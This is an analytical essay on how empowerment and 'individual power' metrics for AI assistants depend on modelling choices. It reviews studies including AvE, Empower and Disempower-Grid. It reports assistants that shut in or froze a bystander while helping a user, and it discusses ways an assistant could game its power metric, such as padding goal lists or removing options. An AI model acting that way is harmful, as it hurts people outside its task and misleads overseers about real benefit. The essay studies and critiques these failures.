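The choice of grid can also hide that someone is about to lose their last bit. Suppose Ada and Ben can each reach only two one-metre squares. On a shared one-metre grid, both have 1 bit, and no gain for Ben could justify taking one of Ada's squares. If Ada is instead measured on a half-metre grid, she has 3 bits, and losing a one-metre square leaves her with 2. That adds $1/8$ to the total of the terms, while raising Ben from 1 bit to 2 removes $1/4$, so the assistant would take the square.

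Heitzig and Potham also argue that an AI following their objective would usually split resources equally. If $m$ units of a resource give a person $f(m)$ bits, the AI prefers an equal split when $f$ has linear, diminishing or even mildly increasing returns. They suggest that a linear $f$ is plausible for money that people use to pay others to make independent choices in their favour. The argument assumes the same $f$ for both people. In the 12-hour example, however, the assistant's model assigns 2 bits per hour to Ada and 1 to Ben. If both start from zero, an assistant following $P$ with $\xi=1$ gives Ada 4 hours 20 minutes and Ben 7 hours 40 minutes, while one following the sum gives Ada all 12 hours.

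### What anonymity assumes

Anonymity seems to prevent favouritism. It requires $P$ to depend only on how many people have each figure, so Ada at 8 bits and Ben at 6 is exactly as good as Ada at 6 and Ben at 8. D'Aspremont and Gevers defend the same axiom for utility, arguing that the list of people's levels matters, "not the names attached to them".

On the two grids, 8 bits for Ada and 6 for Ben correspond to 64 square metres each. If the figures are swapped, Ada has 16 square metres and Ben has 256. Anonymity requires the assistant to be indifferent between these two cases. The axiom treats equal figures as equal situations, so it is fair only if the figures are already comparable, and a designer can't cite it as evidence that they are. It stops an AI from attaching a weight to Ada's name, but a model that depends on who she is has the same effect before the axiom is applied.

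Heitzig and Potham give a reason to think their figures are comparable. Each goal is an event that either happens or doesn't, so a person's ability to attain it is a probability between 0 and 1, discounted for delay. A 50 percent chance of getting out of the building means the same for Ada as for Ben, and nobody can become a "utility monster", somebody whose limitless utility outweighs everyone else's. But the range from 0 to 1 applies to each goal separately and doesn't determine how many goals each person has, or how finely the list divides them. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge in their appendix that some goals may come in many more variations than others, and ask for independent testing of how a system's choice of granularity could produce "convenient" but inaccurate models.

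### Are implicit weights worse than stated ones?

Any rule that covers several people needs weights. Counting everyone's bits equally is a weighting, and so is refusing to compare, which leaves people with whatever empowerment they already have. *Invariant Price of Anarchy* (2025), a study of traffic control, puts an explicit weight $w_i$ on each driver's savings when drivers' costs share a unit. A city could use these weights to favour ambulances, and anyone could see the numbers and object to them. Since every rule has weights, an objection to implicit ones has to be that they are worse than explicit ones like these.

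Weights implied by modeling choices are worse than stated weights in at least one way, because they can change without anybody deciding to change them. If Ada buys a tablet that the assistant can read, her weight under $P$ drops sharply that afternoon. A stated weight changes only when somebody revises it, and that person can be asked why.

Implicit weights also reward odd behaviour. Under the sum, Ben could attract more help by connecting everything he owns to the assistant. Under $P$, he could attract more by switching sensors off to look powerless. An AI that updates its own models could also shift the weights, perhaps unintentionally, by refining its models of some people and not others.

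Whoever sets stated weights may be prejudiced or open to lobbying, whereas a grid size isn't usually chosen to favor or harm anyone. Some implicit weights are also too small to worry about. The 0.15 bits that came from where a person happened to stand relative to the cell boundaries would change her weight by about 11 percent under $P$ with $\xi=1$. The assistant's estimates of what people can do are probably less accurate than that, so the change is hard to object to. A factor of four between identical rooms is harder to excuse, since nobody would defend it as a stated weight.

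Giving people equal stated weights doesn't remove the implicit weights, because the stated and implicit weights multiply. Under the sum, a designer who wants Ada and Ben to count equally despite horizons of 10 and 5 steps has to know the scale factor and set Ada's stated weight to half of Ben's. Under $P$, the designer can cancel Ada's 2-bit shift by multiplying her term by $2^{2\xi}$, but no fixed multiplier can cancel a scale factor, because the resulting distortion changes with Ada's power.

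## What experiments with people and with AI assistants have assumed

To correct an implicit weight, a designer has to know which settings produced each person's figure. Psychologists have measured people's output in bits since the 1950s, and AI researchers have built several assistants designed to raise a person's empowerment. In both kinds of work, the experimenters chose the list of options and which outcomes counted, and few of them compared two people's figures.

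### Bits per second

In 1954, the psychologist Paul Fitts had people tap back and forth between two metal plates with a stylus, as fast as they could. He varied the width $W$ of the plates and the distance $A$ between them, and he assigned each movement a difficulty of $\log_2(2A/W)$ bits. Doubling the distance or halving the width adds 1 bit. With plates 1 inch wide and 4 inches apart, each tap has a difficulty of 3 bits, so a person who takes 0.3 seconds per tap works at 10 bits per second. Fitts found rates of about 10 bits per second for most of the widths and distances he tried.

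Fitts's bits aren't quite the same as the bits of empowerment. Someone who taps back and forth can't choose which plate comes next, so an observer learns nothing about a decision from the tap. Fitts's number measures how small the target is relative to the distance, by analogy with Shannon's formula for a noisy channel. Later researchers on pointing devices preferred $\log_2(A/W+1)$, which gives the same tap 2.32 bits instead of 3.

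Zheng and Meister found a similar rate across a much wider range of behavior. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026), an article on brain–computer interfaces, describes their survey of typing, movement, perception and memory, where the rates were typically about 10 bits per second. The rate is how much uncertainty about the outcome a person can remove each second, given a task and a set of possible actions. In typing, the choice of key counts because it changes the text, but pressing a key harder or blinking between keystrokes doesn't.

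The information rate calculated for typing depends heavily on which texts an observer expects. A fast typist produces about 10 characters a second. English is so predictable that, by Shannon's rough estimate, each character carries only about 1 bit, so her rate is about 10 bits per second. If she were equally likely to type any of 32 symbols each time, each keystroke would carry 5 bits, and her rate would be 50 bits per second. She couldn't type random characters that fast, so 50 is too high, but 10 applies to someone writing ordinary English.

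One objection to a rate as low as 10 bits per second is that it leaves out most of what a body does. A person walking over rough ground constantly corrects her balance. Those corrections could add a great deal if the outcome is the path of each foot, but they add nothing if it is the street she ends up in. The figure is therefore specific to people doing certain tasks with fairly coarse outcomes.

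An assistant could still use the rate to limit how many bits of deliberate choice it counts within a horizon. The text field on Ada's tablet added 5,000 bits to her figure. At 10 bits per second, she would need more than eight minutes to choose that many bits, so a model with a five-minute horizon shouldn't count all of them. But comparing people's rates wouldn't show who has more power, since a prisoner can type as fast as anyone else.

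### Selecting targets with brain signals

A brain–computer interface lets a person choose letters or commands through recorded brain activity. Researchers usually report its speed as an information transfer rate. With $N$ equally likely targets and accuracy $P$, each selection carries

$$B=\log_2N+P\log_2P+(1-P)\log_2\frac{1-P}{N-1}$$

bits, as long as wrong selections fall evenly on the other targets. Under those conditions, $B$ is the capacity of the channel from the target the user intends to the one the computer registers. It is her empowerment over a single selection, with the targets as her action set.

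Suppose Ada and Ben both hit the intended target 90 percent of the time. Ada's screen shows 26 letters, so she has 3.77 bits per selection. Ben's shows 4 arrows, so he has 1.37. Part of this gap may reflect a real difference in ability, because picking one target out of 26 is harder. But nobody has tested Ben with 26 targets, and with only 4 his figure can't exceed 2 bits however good his signals are. Better electrodes that raised both of them to 95 percent accuracy would add 0.41 bits for Ada and 0.26 for Ben, so the same improvement would count 1.6 times as much for her in a sum of bits.

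Two people can also have nearly the same figure and differ greatly in what they can do. A user who selects from 26 letters with 50 percent accuracy gets 1.38 bits per selection, slightly more than Ben. If she corrects mistakes with a delete key that also fails half the time, she makes no progress on average. An error-correcting code over many selections could recover the 1.38 bits, but people don't use such codes when they spell.

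Comparisons between studies have further problems. If every mistake lands on one particular neighbor of the intended letter, a user with 26 letters and 90 percent accuracy has 4.23 bits per selection, and the formula understates her figure by 0.46. If she writes English, she doesn't use the letters equally often, so the formula overstates how much her text conveys. Studies can also count time differently. At 2 seconds per selection, 3.77 bits come to 113 bits per minute, but a study that also counts a 1-second pause between selections would report 75 for the same user. These problems matter little to a laboratory that tests one interface on one person from week to week, because the same conventions apply each time.

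### Moving blocks and landing a spacecraft

An assistant that tries to empower somebody needs a number that rises when she gains control, but it doesn't need to know how fast she makes choices. *AvE*, the 2020 paper that used a fast-to-compute proxy for capacity, describes two assistants that use different numbers.

The first experiment uses a grid where heavy blocks trap a simulated person. The assistant can move the blocks and sees where she is, but it doesn't know her goal. For each situation, the researchers sampled 1,000 trajectories, counted the distinct final arrangements of the person and the blocks, and took the logarithm of that count. This is a sampled version of $\log_2 k$, so the result differs from bits by at most a constant factor, which depends on the base of the logarithm.

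In 100 trials with the person trapped in the centre of the grid, she reached her goal every time, in 4.8 steps on average. The researchers compared this with an assistant that inferred her goal from her movements. When it considered only two possible goals, including the right one, it also succeeded every time, in 2.57 steps. When it treated every square as a possible goal, it succeeded half the time. It sometimes put a block on the square she wanted, and she then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no further clues.

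The second assistant helped 20 real people play Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a craft between two flags. This copilot shared the controls and could override the player. Computing empowerment was too slow for this, so the researchers rolled out ten random trajectories from each state and used the variance of the lander's final positions instead. They multiplied this variance by 0.001 and added it to the copilot's reward for landing successfully.

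Each participant played 50 rounds with this copilot and 50 with one trained without the extra term. Players landed successfully 33 percent of the time with the term and 17 percent without it. They rated the copilot trained with the term higher for making parts of the task easier (6.4 against 5.55 on a seven-point scale). They also rated their own control higher with it (4.7 against 3.6), but that difference wasn't significant once the researchers corrected for asking several questions.

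The coefficient of 0.001 sets how much control counts relative to landing. The researchers found it by trying values from 0.00001 to 10 with simulated players. When it was too high, the copilot overrode the player and hovered in the air, because a hovering craft can still reach many places.

Variance is a poor basis for comparing people. Its unit is a squared distance, so switching from metres to feet multiplies everyone's variance by about 11. It also increases when outcomes are farther apart, even if there are fewer of them. Suppose Ada can reach only the two ends of a 20-metre corridor, while Ben can stop at any of 21 points a metre apart along it. If all their reachable points are equally likely, Ada's variance is 100 square metres and Ben's is 37, although Ada has only 1 bit of empowerment and Ben has 4.4.

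Variance also distorts comparisons of gains. Doubling the reach of a person whose variance is 1 square metre adds 3 square metres, while doubling the reach of a person whose variance is 100 adds 300. Yet each person gains about 1 bit if control is precise. An assistant that added up variances to decide whom to help would therefore favour whoever could already go furthest. Taking half the logarithm of the variance would roughly recover the comparison in bits if noise were small and equal everywhere. *AvE* acknowledges that its proxy depends on these two conditions, but noise is unlikely to be equal across two people's lives.

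### Measuring what a person actually does

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, the 2024 paper that used the assistant's view of the whole scene, replaced capacity with "effective empowerment", the mutual information between the person's current action and a later state while she behaves as she normally does. The later state is a random number of steps ahead, averaging $1/(1-\gamma)$ for a discount $\gamma$. The assistant tries to raise the discounted total of this quantity over time.

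The practical argument for measuring empowerment from a person's actual behavior is that an assistant can observe what she does, but not what a more capable version of her might do. The ethical argument is that the assistant will then tend to make available the states she heads for, instead of every state she could conceivably reach.

Measuring empowerment by how people actually spend their time makes those with strong habits seem less empowered than others with the same options. Say Ada and Ben can each choose any of 64 squares. Ben spreads his time evenly over them and has 6 bits. Ada spends nine tenths of her time in her armchair and spreads the rest evenly over the other 63 squares, so she has only 1.07 bits. If the assistant doubles the number of squares each can choose and neither changes their habits, Ben gains 1 bit and Ada gains 0.10. Ada is as free to move as Ben, but an assistant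 that adds up their bits would count her extra squares about a tenth as much as his because she spends most of her time in her armchair.

The method estimates the information with neural networks trained to tell which future states follow from which actions. The estimate can be off by an additive constant, and the paper correctly notes that this doesn't affect which policy is best for the person it serves. If someone trained a separate estimator for each of two people, each person's estimate would be shifted by its own constant. With $\gamma=0.99$, a constant of 0.1 nats per step adds up to 10 nats, or about 14 bits. A shift that large would easily determine whom the worst-off rule helps.

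The paper also proves a link between effective empowerment and reward. Suppose a person's possible reward functions are spread evenly and she is able to reach every state. Then, for a long enough horizon,

$$\sqrt{\mathcal E}\le\frac{\beta}{e}\,\mathcal J,$$

where $\mathcal E$ is her effective empowerment, $\mathcal J$ is the average reward she obtains over all those reward functions, $e$ is the base of natural logarithms and $\beta$ says how consistently she picks better actions. High empowerment therefore guarantees some average reward. The guarantee averages over everything she might want, so it doesn't establish that equal figures are worth the same to two people with particular goals. It also contains $\beta$, and two people with different values of $\beta$ would get different guarantees from the same number of bits.

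In tests, the assistant worked only with simulated people. On the block-moving task, it matched the proxy from *AvE* with two blocks and beat it with more. In Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, its partner was a program trained to imitate recorded play. In a cramped kitchen, the pair scored 91, compared with 69 for a random helper and 5 for one that followed the variance proxy. Changing the measure of control changed the help that a single simulated partner received from useful to worse than random.

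The experiments assume one human, but the paper points out that the same calculation can treat everyone other than the assistant as a single agent. If those people act independently and influence separate things, their bits add up. A household that used the method this way would have adopted the sum of bits as its rule for combining its members' empowerment, probably without anyone noticing. The paper warns practitioners to think about whose empowerment they maximize, given historical inequalities of power. It also observes that flipping one sign would make an assistant that minimizes a person's empowerment, which somebody could use to handicap a political opponent.

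### Stopping where the decisions begin

In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to coding assistants that run on large language models. The assistant suggests the next piece of code, and the programmer accepts or rejects it and keeps typing. Long suggestions often start well and then commit the programmer to something she didn't want.

Empower trains a coding assistant on existing programs and needs no feedback from users. It cuts a program at a random point and uses a language model to estimate the probability of the original continuation up to each possible length. It then trains the assistant to write the longest stretch whose probability stays above $2^{-\eta}$, where $\eta$ is a threshold in bits, and stop there. Predictable text reveals little about the programmer's choices, so typing it gives her little influence. The assistant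 writes it for her and lets her take over at the next real decision.

The connection with empowerment runs through a chain of approximations. Ellis and colleagues consider only the next token (a word or a fragment of one) and measure how much information it carries about the text that follows. That information can't exceed the entropy of the token, and they estimate the entropy from a single sample:

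$$I(\text{next token};\text{future text})\le H(\text{next token})\approx-\log_2\hat\pi(\text{next token}).$$

Here $\hat\pi$ is the probability that the language model assigns, given the text so far. The result is still in bits, but it is a rough estimate of an upper bound, and it reflects how unexpected the programmer's text is under the language model as much as it reflects the programmer's control.

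The threshold was 0.32 bits in the simulated tests, which requires a continuation to be at least 80 percent likely. For the study with real people, the researchers used 4 bits, which lowers the minimum to about 6 percent, because participants in a pilot tended to prefer it. The training programs were solutions that Gemma 3, a Google language model, had written to 4,138 programming problems, so a model also stood in for the human author. Assistants trained this way raised a simulated programmer's success rate by an average of 192 percent over a baseline that learned from human-style completions without the threshold.

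Eighteen programmers then took part in a double-blind study. Each worked on one of two Python problems for 25 minutes alone and for 15 minutes with each of two assistants, Empower and an untrained model whose suggestions stopped at 20 tokens.

| | Empower | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Average length of a suggestion | 43.6 characters | 82.2 characters |
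| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

Of 18 participants, 14 (78 percent) said they would enjoy using Empower more ($p=0.015$). That $p$-value matches a one-sided test, which only looks for a preference in Empower's favor. A two-sided test gives 0.031, which is still below 0.05, but the sample was small and participants worked on only two competition-style problems. Empower was also chosen by 61 percent as the assistant that made more relevant suggestions, which could easily be chance ($p=0.24$).

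The method could favor programmers whose code the language model predicts well. Suppose the threshold is 4 bits, and the average surprisal under the model is 0.2 bits per token for Ada's conventional code and 1 bit for Ben's unusual code. The assistant would train on stretches of about 20 tokens for code like hers and about 4 for code like his. If Ben's code is hard to predict only because the model was trained on little code like it, the method would overestimate his influence and leave him to type more himself. A noise-based calculation would instead underestimate his influence.

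### The settings side by side

| | Person's actions | Tracked variables | What counts as different | Horizon | Computed quantity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AvE*, grid | Step to any free neighboring square | Positions of person and blocks | Each distinct final arrangement | Fixed number of steps | Logarithm of a count, in bits up to the base |
| *AvE*, Lunar Lander | Six thruster combinations | Position of the lander | Final positions, by distance | Fixed number of steps | Variance, a proxy in squared distance |
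| *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* | One current action | The whole scene, as images in Overcooked | Future states that the networks can tell apart | Random, $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps on average | Information under actual behavior, in nats plus an unknown constant |
| Ellis and colleagues | Accept or reject, then the next token | Text of the program | Any difference in the text | One token | Estimated upper bound on information, in bits |

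Comparing these numbers across rows would not mean much. The two studies with real participants avoid this problem because each person tried both assistants, so the comparisons are within the same person. The studies report landings, preferences and accepted suggestions, but not any participant's empowerment in bits.

### Help that disempowers a bystander

Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *When Empowerment Disempowers*, added a second person. They built Disempower-Grid, a set of small simulated worlds with a user, whom the assistant serves, and a bystander, whom it doesn't. Both people move one square at a time and can't pass through each other or move the boxes. Each is rewarded for reaching a goal, in some worlds after collecting a key. They don't compete, since both can stand on the goal square at once.

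Yang and colleagues first trained the user and the bystander together, alongside an assistant that acted at random. They then froze those two and trained the assistant, which never saw anyone's goal, to raise a measure of the user's control. The assistant's stated objective gave zero weight to the same measure for the bystander.

They tried four measures, all calculated as if the user moved at random. The first is the mutual information, in bits, between the user's actions and final state, and the second is the variance proxy. The third, discrete choice, counts the states the user can reach in exactly $T$ steps. The fourth, entropic choice, is the entropy of the final state. It is also in bits, but it includes randomness that the user doesn't control, such as obstruction by the bystander.

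The first measure assumes random behavior, which gives a lower bound on capacity, the quantity in the original definition. Yang and colleagues describe the measure as a lower bound on the user's effective empowerment, on the grounds that random behavior has the highest entropy, but it can be higher than effective empowerment. The visitor who presses the left button nine times in ten has 0.47 bits of effective empowerment, while uniformly random presses would give 1 bit.

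In the first world, a box and a narrow hallway separate a trapped user from the rest of the grid. The assistant learns to push the box to one side, which frees the user and shuts the bystander in. It could help the user just as much by stepping out of the way. It could also pull the box back afterward, but it never does, because its objective does not depend on the bystander.

The result held when the researchers changed what the assistant could do. An assistant that could push boxes but not pull them helped the user less but disempowered the bystander about as much. An assistant that had no body and could move any box on the grid also disempowered the bystander. In the fourth world, the assistant could also freeze the bystander for four steps, and it did so more often as training went on. A frozen bystander probably gets in the user's way less often. The bystander's loss was statistically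 significant in all four worlds and for all four measures.

Yang and colleagues then moved the key and the goal around to make 110 versions of the first world. The assistant disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. In the other four, the goal was in the hallway, where the assistant couldn't block it with the box. Yang and colleagues counted a version as disempowering if the user's empowerment rose between the first and last five rounds of training while the bystander's fell. This criterion sets no minimum loss, so the count doesn't measure how much empowerment the bystanders lost. The training curves for the first world show the bystander's reward falling along with their empowerment.

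The bystander began that world with more empowerment and more reward than the user, so a rule to help the worst-off first would also have started with the user. The stronger objection is that the bystander's loss was unnecessary, since the user could have got out without it. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that they designed the layouts by hand, that the effect needs a bottleneck such as a narrow hallway, and that they trapped the user in a corner to make the contrast as strong as possible.

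As a remedy, they had the assistant raise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They expected this simple fix to fall short, but it largely worked. Across the 106 layouts, the bystander ended with significantly more empowerment than under the original objective. Compared with a random assistant, the bystander had about 2 percent more empowerment in the layouts where it gained, and about 0.6 percent less in the rest, which wasn't a significant difference. The main text gives the share of layouts with a gain as 52 percent, but the appendix counts 51 of 106, which is 48 percent.

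Compared with the original objective, the joint one significantly lowered the user's reward and raised the bystander's. In the original layout, both people still did better than with a random assistant. Whether the user's loss is acceptable depends on what obligations an assistant has to someone it wasn't assigned to help. The experiments tested only two weightings, one that counted the bystander equally with the user and one that didn't count the bystander at all.

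In these worlds, equal weights treated the user and the bystander equally, or nearly so. Both had the same moves, horizon and description of the grid, so their empowerment was measured the same way. Yang and colleagues doubt that the approach would extend to many bystanders, because the assistant would need to know what each of them can do. A hospital robot may have a detailed model of the nurse it works for and almost none of the patients in the corridor. If it added up their empowerment, the sum would partly reflect how little it knew about the patients.

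### Nobody has varied one person's settings

None of these experiments changed the grid, horizon, action set or tracked variables for one person and then checked whom the assistant helped. Yang and colleagues came closest when they replaced the whole measure, but they had already chosen which user it applied to, and the bystander lost under every version. The 2026 papers by Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, on the board of switches, and by Shah and colleagues, on sensor matrices, do not include this test either.

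Experiments could start with Disempower-Grid, since training all three agents on one layout with one objective takes 55 seconds on a single graphics card. Suppose pushing a box lets a user in a corner reach 8 squares instead of 2, a gain of 2 bits, but lets a bystander reach only 16 squares instead of 32, a loss of 1 bit. An assistant that raises the sum of their empowerment pushes the box. If the experimenter gave the bystander a horizon too short to reach the far squares, the loss would not be counted, and the assistant would push the box even if the user gained almost nothing. If a different setting tripled the bystander's figures, the loss would count as 3 bits, and the assistant would leave the user in the corner.

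## Measuring power by attainable goals instead

Empowerment counts influence that a person may have no use for, so a board of useless switches can score higher than open doors. Heitzig and Potham proposed a rival measure, individual power, in August 2025 and revised it in August 2026. Individual power avoids this problem by combining a person's chances of attaining each of many possible goals if she pursued it. The AI doesn't need to know which of these goals she has.

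### From a list of goals to a number of bits

Heitzig and Potham define a goal as a set of states of the world, namely the states in which the person has what she wanted. For each goal $g$, the AI calculates a discounted chance of attaining it from the current state $s$:

$$C_g(s)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } s \text{ is in } g\\ 0 & \text{if everything has ended without } g\\ \gamma_h\,\mathbb{E}\,[C_g(s')] & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

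where $s'$ is the next state. The average depends on the AI's model of how the person would act if she wanted $g$, how other people would act and what the AI itself would do. The person's individual power is then

$$I_h(s)=\log_2\sum_g C_g(s)^{\zeta}.$$

Suppose Ada is in her armchair and her list has four goals. With $\gamma_h=0.9$ and $\zeta=2$, the calculation goes like this:

| Goal | Chance | Steps away | Discounted chance | Squared |
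|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be in the armchair | 100% | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Be in the kitchen | 100% | 1 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Be in the bathroom, past a door that often sticks | 80% | 2 | 0.65 | 0.42 |
| Be in the garden, which is locked | 0% | – | 0 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 2.23, so Ada has the equivalent of 2.23 certain, immediate goals, or 1.16 bits. Repairing the door would raise her figure to 1.30 bits. Unlocking the garden, if it is also two steps away, would raise it to 1.53 bits.

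A larger exponent $\zeta$ gives reliable goals more weight. A person who can choose between two certain outcomes has 1 bit. If she can only choose between two coin tosses, with four different outcomes in total, she can attain each outcome with probability 1/2. She then has 1 bit with $\zeta=1$ but 0 bits with $\zeta=2$.

Heitzig and Potham derive this formula from axioms. They assume that the goals' names don't matter, that the figure rises with each chance, and that goals with unchanged chances don't affect comparisons between situations. The figure must then depend on a sum with one term per goal. Adding an unattainable goal must not change the figure, so a chance of zero contributes zero. They also require that shifting some chance from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one raises the figure, and that multiplying every chance by the same discount factor doesn't change how situations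 rank. Given these conditions, each term must be a power of the chance, with an exponent above 1. The logarithm follows from requiring that a person's power in two unrelated parts of life add up.

The choice of 2 for $\zeta$ has weaker support. Suppose the list divides the possible outcomes into $k$ goals. Someone who can bring about any of them has $\log_2 k$ bits, and someone who faces one fixed outcome has zero. Someone who can't influence which goal is met, when all $k$ are equally likely, has $(1-\zeta)\log_2 k$ bits. Heitzig and Potham interpret this last case as nature having all the power, and they pick $\zeta=2$ so that this case is as far below zero as full control is above it. That symmetry doesn't show that facing a random one of 64 outcomes is 6 bits worse than facing a fixed one.

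The 2025 paper lists comparability across humans as a design requirement for the chance of attaining a single goal, which runs from 0 to 1 for everybody, but not for the sum over a person's goals.

### How it relates to empowerment

When each outcome is a goal, individual power matches empowerment if every action has a certain outcome, but the two can differ if outcomes are uncertain. Heitzig and Potham prove that with a single step, $\zeta=1$ and a fully rational person, individual power is at least as large as empowerment. For such a person it is

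$$I_h=\log_2 Z,\qquad Z=\sum_s\max_a p(s\mid a),$$

because she picks the best action for each goal. The proof resembles the upper bound in the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, where the capacity is never higher than the top score of any action. Here each action is scored against a reference mix in which outcome $s$ has probability $\max_a p(s\mid a)/Z$. No action makes any outcome more than $Z$ times as likely as the mix does, so no score exceeds $\log_2 Z$.

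The panel with two buttons and a lamp shows the size of the difference.

| Lamp | Empowerment | Individual power, $\zeta=1$ | Individual power, $\zeta=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Wrong one time in ten | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Wrong half the time | 0 | 0 | −1 |

In the last row, individual power with $\zeta=2$ is below empowerment, so the bound fails for the value of $\zeta$ that Heitzig and Potham recommend. For $\zeta$ above 1, they prove a bound only on a modified empowerment that subtracts a penalty for unpredictable outcomes.

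People with similar empowerment can differ in individual power. For example, the brain–computer interface user with 26 letters and 50 percent accuracy has almost the same empowerment as the one with 4 arrows and 90 percent accuracy. If each target is a goal and $\zeta=2$, the first has 2.70 bits of individual power and the second has 1.70. The more accurate user would have more individual power only if $\zeta$ were above about 3.2.

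### Too many options

Individual power can fall when a person gets more options, because the AI's model can include her mistakes. A common model of bounded rationality, the Boltzmann model, makes the probability of each action proportional to $e^{\beta v}$, where $v$ is how well the action serves her goal and $\beta$ is how consistently she picks better actions. If one of $k$ options attains her goal and the others don't, she picks the right one with probability $e^{\beta}/(e^{\beta}+k-1)$. Her power is therefore

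$$I_h=\log_2 k-\zeta\log_2\frac{e^{\beta}+k-1}{e^{\beta}}.$$

The first term rises with $k$, but the second eventually outweighs it. Heitzig and Potham calculate that the figure is highest at

$$k\approx\frac{e^{\beta}-1}{\zeta-1}.$$

Suppose the assistant's model gives Ada $\beta=3$ and Ben $\beta=2$. With $\zeta=2$, Ada's best menu has 19 options and Ben's has 6.

| Options | Empowerment of either | Ada's individual power, $\beta=3$ | Ben's individual power, $\beta=2$ |
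|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 bits | 1.60 bits | 1.02 bits |
| 8 | 3 | 2.14 | 1.08 |
| 16 | 4 | 2.39 | 0.80 |
| 64 | 6 | 1.90 | −0.50 |
| 256 | 8 | 0.45 | −2.30 |

An assistant that maximized empowerment would keep adding options, however confusing the menu became. One that maximized individual power would stop, which is an advantage, but the stopping point is odd. At the menu size that maximizes individual power, the person gets what she wants with a probability of about $(\zeta-1)/\zeta$, which is one half for $\zeta=2$. Ada would succeed 53 percent of the time with her 19 options, and she might well prefer 8 options and a 74 percent chance of success.

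Once the Boltzmann model allows for mistakes, duplicate actions also affect individual power, because each extra option is one more way to go wrong. Suppose Ada has eight options, one of which is to stay put, and the model lists twelve more phrases for staying put. Her empowerment is still 3 bits, but her individual power falls from 2.14 bits to 1.48.

### Assuming that some people are less rational

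Ada and Ben have different figures in the table only because the assistant assigned them different values of $\beta$. If both have eight options, Ada's figure is 1.06 bits higher. Doubling their options raises her figure by 0.25 bits and lowers his by 0.28. An assistant that underestimated Ben's $\beta$ would have a reason to take options away from him, since cutting them from 19 to 6 would raise his measured power by 0.41 bits.

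The error would also change how much weight the assistant gave Ben. Under $P$, which gives more weight to people with less power, his lower figure at eight options would give him about twice Ada's weight when $\xi=1$. He would get more of the assistant's attention, but some of it would go into simplifying his life in ways he didn't need.

An error in $\beta$ can also change how the assistant treats orders. Heitzig and Potham analyse a robot that can commit to acting only after a person has confirmed her order a certain number of times. Suppose the robot's objective counts only her present power, and her discount factor is 0.99. If she makes a mistake one time in ten, the robot does best to ask for one confirmation. By the same formula, if she makes a mistake one time in a hundred, it does best to obey at once. The robot could therefore treat two equally careful people differently if it had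 estimated their error rates differently.

Heitzig and Potham's fuller model of behavior has more parameters that can differ between people. A person acts from habit with some probability and otherwise follows the Boltzmann model, and she has her own beliefs about what others will do. They suggest that $\beta$ might vary with the situation, which would give the AI a reason to favour situations in which people think clearly. They also suggest that the AI might estimate $\beta$ from observation. These estimates are likely to be worst for people whom the AI has rarely seen or whose habits it doesn't understand, and it could mistake their pursuit of an unfamiliar goal for an error.

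Giving everybody the same $\beta$ would remove these differences, but it would also hide real ones. An assistant that ignored someone's dementia would offer her options she couldn't use and record a gain in her power.

### How the list divides goals

Even when everyone is fully rational and certain to reach any goal immediately, the list of goals can produce the same 2-bit gap as the two grids. If Ada's goals are the 256 half-metre squares in her room and Ben's are the 64 one-metre squares in his, she has 8 bits and he has 6.

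The gap remains when the chances of reaching the goals are lower. If each goal on a list is divided into $m$ variations that are exactly as attainable as the original, the sum is $m$ times larger and the figure shifts up by $\log_2 m$ bits. Tracking more parts of a person's life can instead multiply the figure by a scale factor, because power in unrelated parts adds up. In the example where a joystick controls six variables for Ada and two for Ben, a list with every combination of settings gives her 18 bits and him 6, the same as their empowerment, and a steadier joystick again adds three times as much for her as for him.

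Dividing goals unevenly, a problem Heitzig and Potham acknowledge, can also mislead an AI that serves only one person. Suppose Ada can go outdoors, cook, see friends or drink tea, all with certainty. If these count as four goals, losing any one lowers her measured power by 0.42 bits. If each of 60 kinds of tea counts as a separate goal instead, losing the outdoors lowers it by 0.02 bits and losing all tea lowers it by 4.39.

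The choice of goal list matters even when everybody has the same one. A goal can be any set of states, so a designer could include every combination of the 64 squares, such as "be in square 3 or square 40". Someone who can reach every square would then have about 64 bits, if delays don't count. Someone stuck in one square would have 63 bits, because half of all the combinations include her square. On a list of single squares, the first person would have 6 bits and the second would have zero.

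The 2025 paper reports a small experiment in which a robot shared a simulated grid with a person who couldn't open a locked door. Each open cell was a possible goal. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way, without knowing which cell the person wanted to reach. With only one person, cell size had little chance to matter, because opening the door would help on almost any grid.

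An AI that controls the list can also raise people's figures without helping them. Under the axioms, adding a goal that someone can attain always raises her figure, and adding one that she can't attain doesn't lower it. Listing sixty kinds of tea as separate goals would therefore look like progress. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues discuss this kind of gaming and an "architectural repair" in a separate manuscript. It doesn't appear to be public yet, so nobody outside the group can check whether the repair would also prevent unequal lists for different people.

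Heitzig and Potham suggest, as future work, that the AI could form beliefs about what a person wants and replace the plain sum over goals with an average weighted by those beliefs. Splitting a goal into four variations would then split its weight among them and leave the figure unchanged. With equal weights, averaging subtracts the logarithm of the list's length, so Ada's 8 bits and Ben's 6 would both become zero, the highest possible score. However, someone whose list had only two goals, both attainable, would also score zero. Setting the weights would also require the AI to know something about what people want, which individual power was designed to avoid.

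### Making every state a goal

Heitzig and Potham's appendix also offers a way to avoid choosing a separate list, which is to make every state in the AI's world model a goal. If the AI assumes that a person heading for a distant state simply aims for each next state on the way, her power follows from a recursion:

$$2^{I_h(s)}=1+\gamma_h^{\zeta}\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,\text{ aiming for }s')^{\zeta}\;2^{I_h(s')}.$$

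The 1 counts the current state, which she has already attained. When different paths can lead to the same state, the formula counts each path as a separate goal. This makes the calculation easier and means there is no list of goals for anyone to manipulate. But the 2025 paper had rejected a similar idea, making each final state a goal, partly because such goals "would not behave well under world model refinements". The worked examples below, with $\gamma_h=0.9$ and $\zeta=2$, support that earlier judgment.

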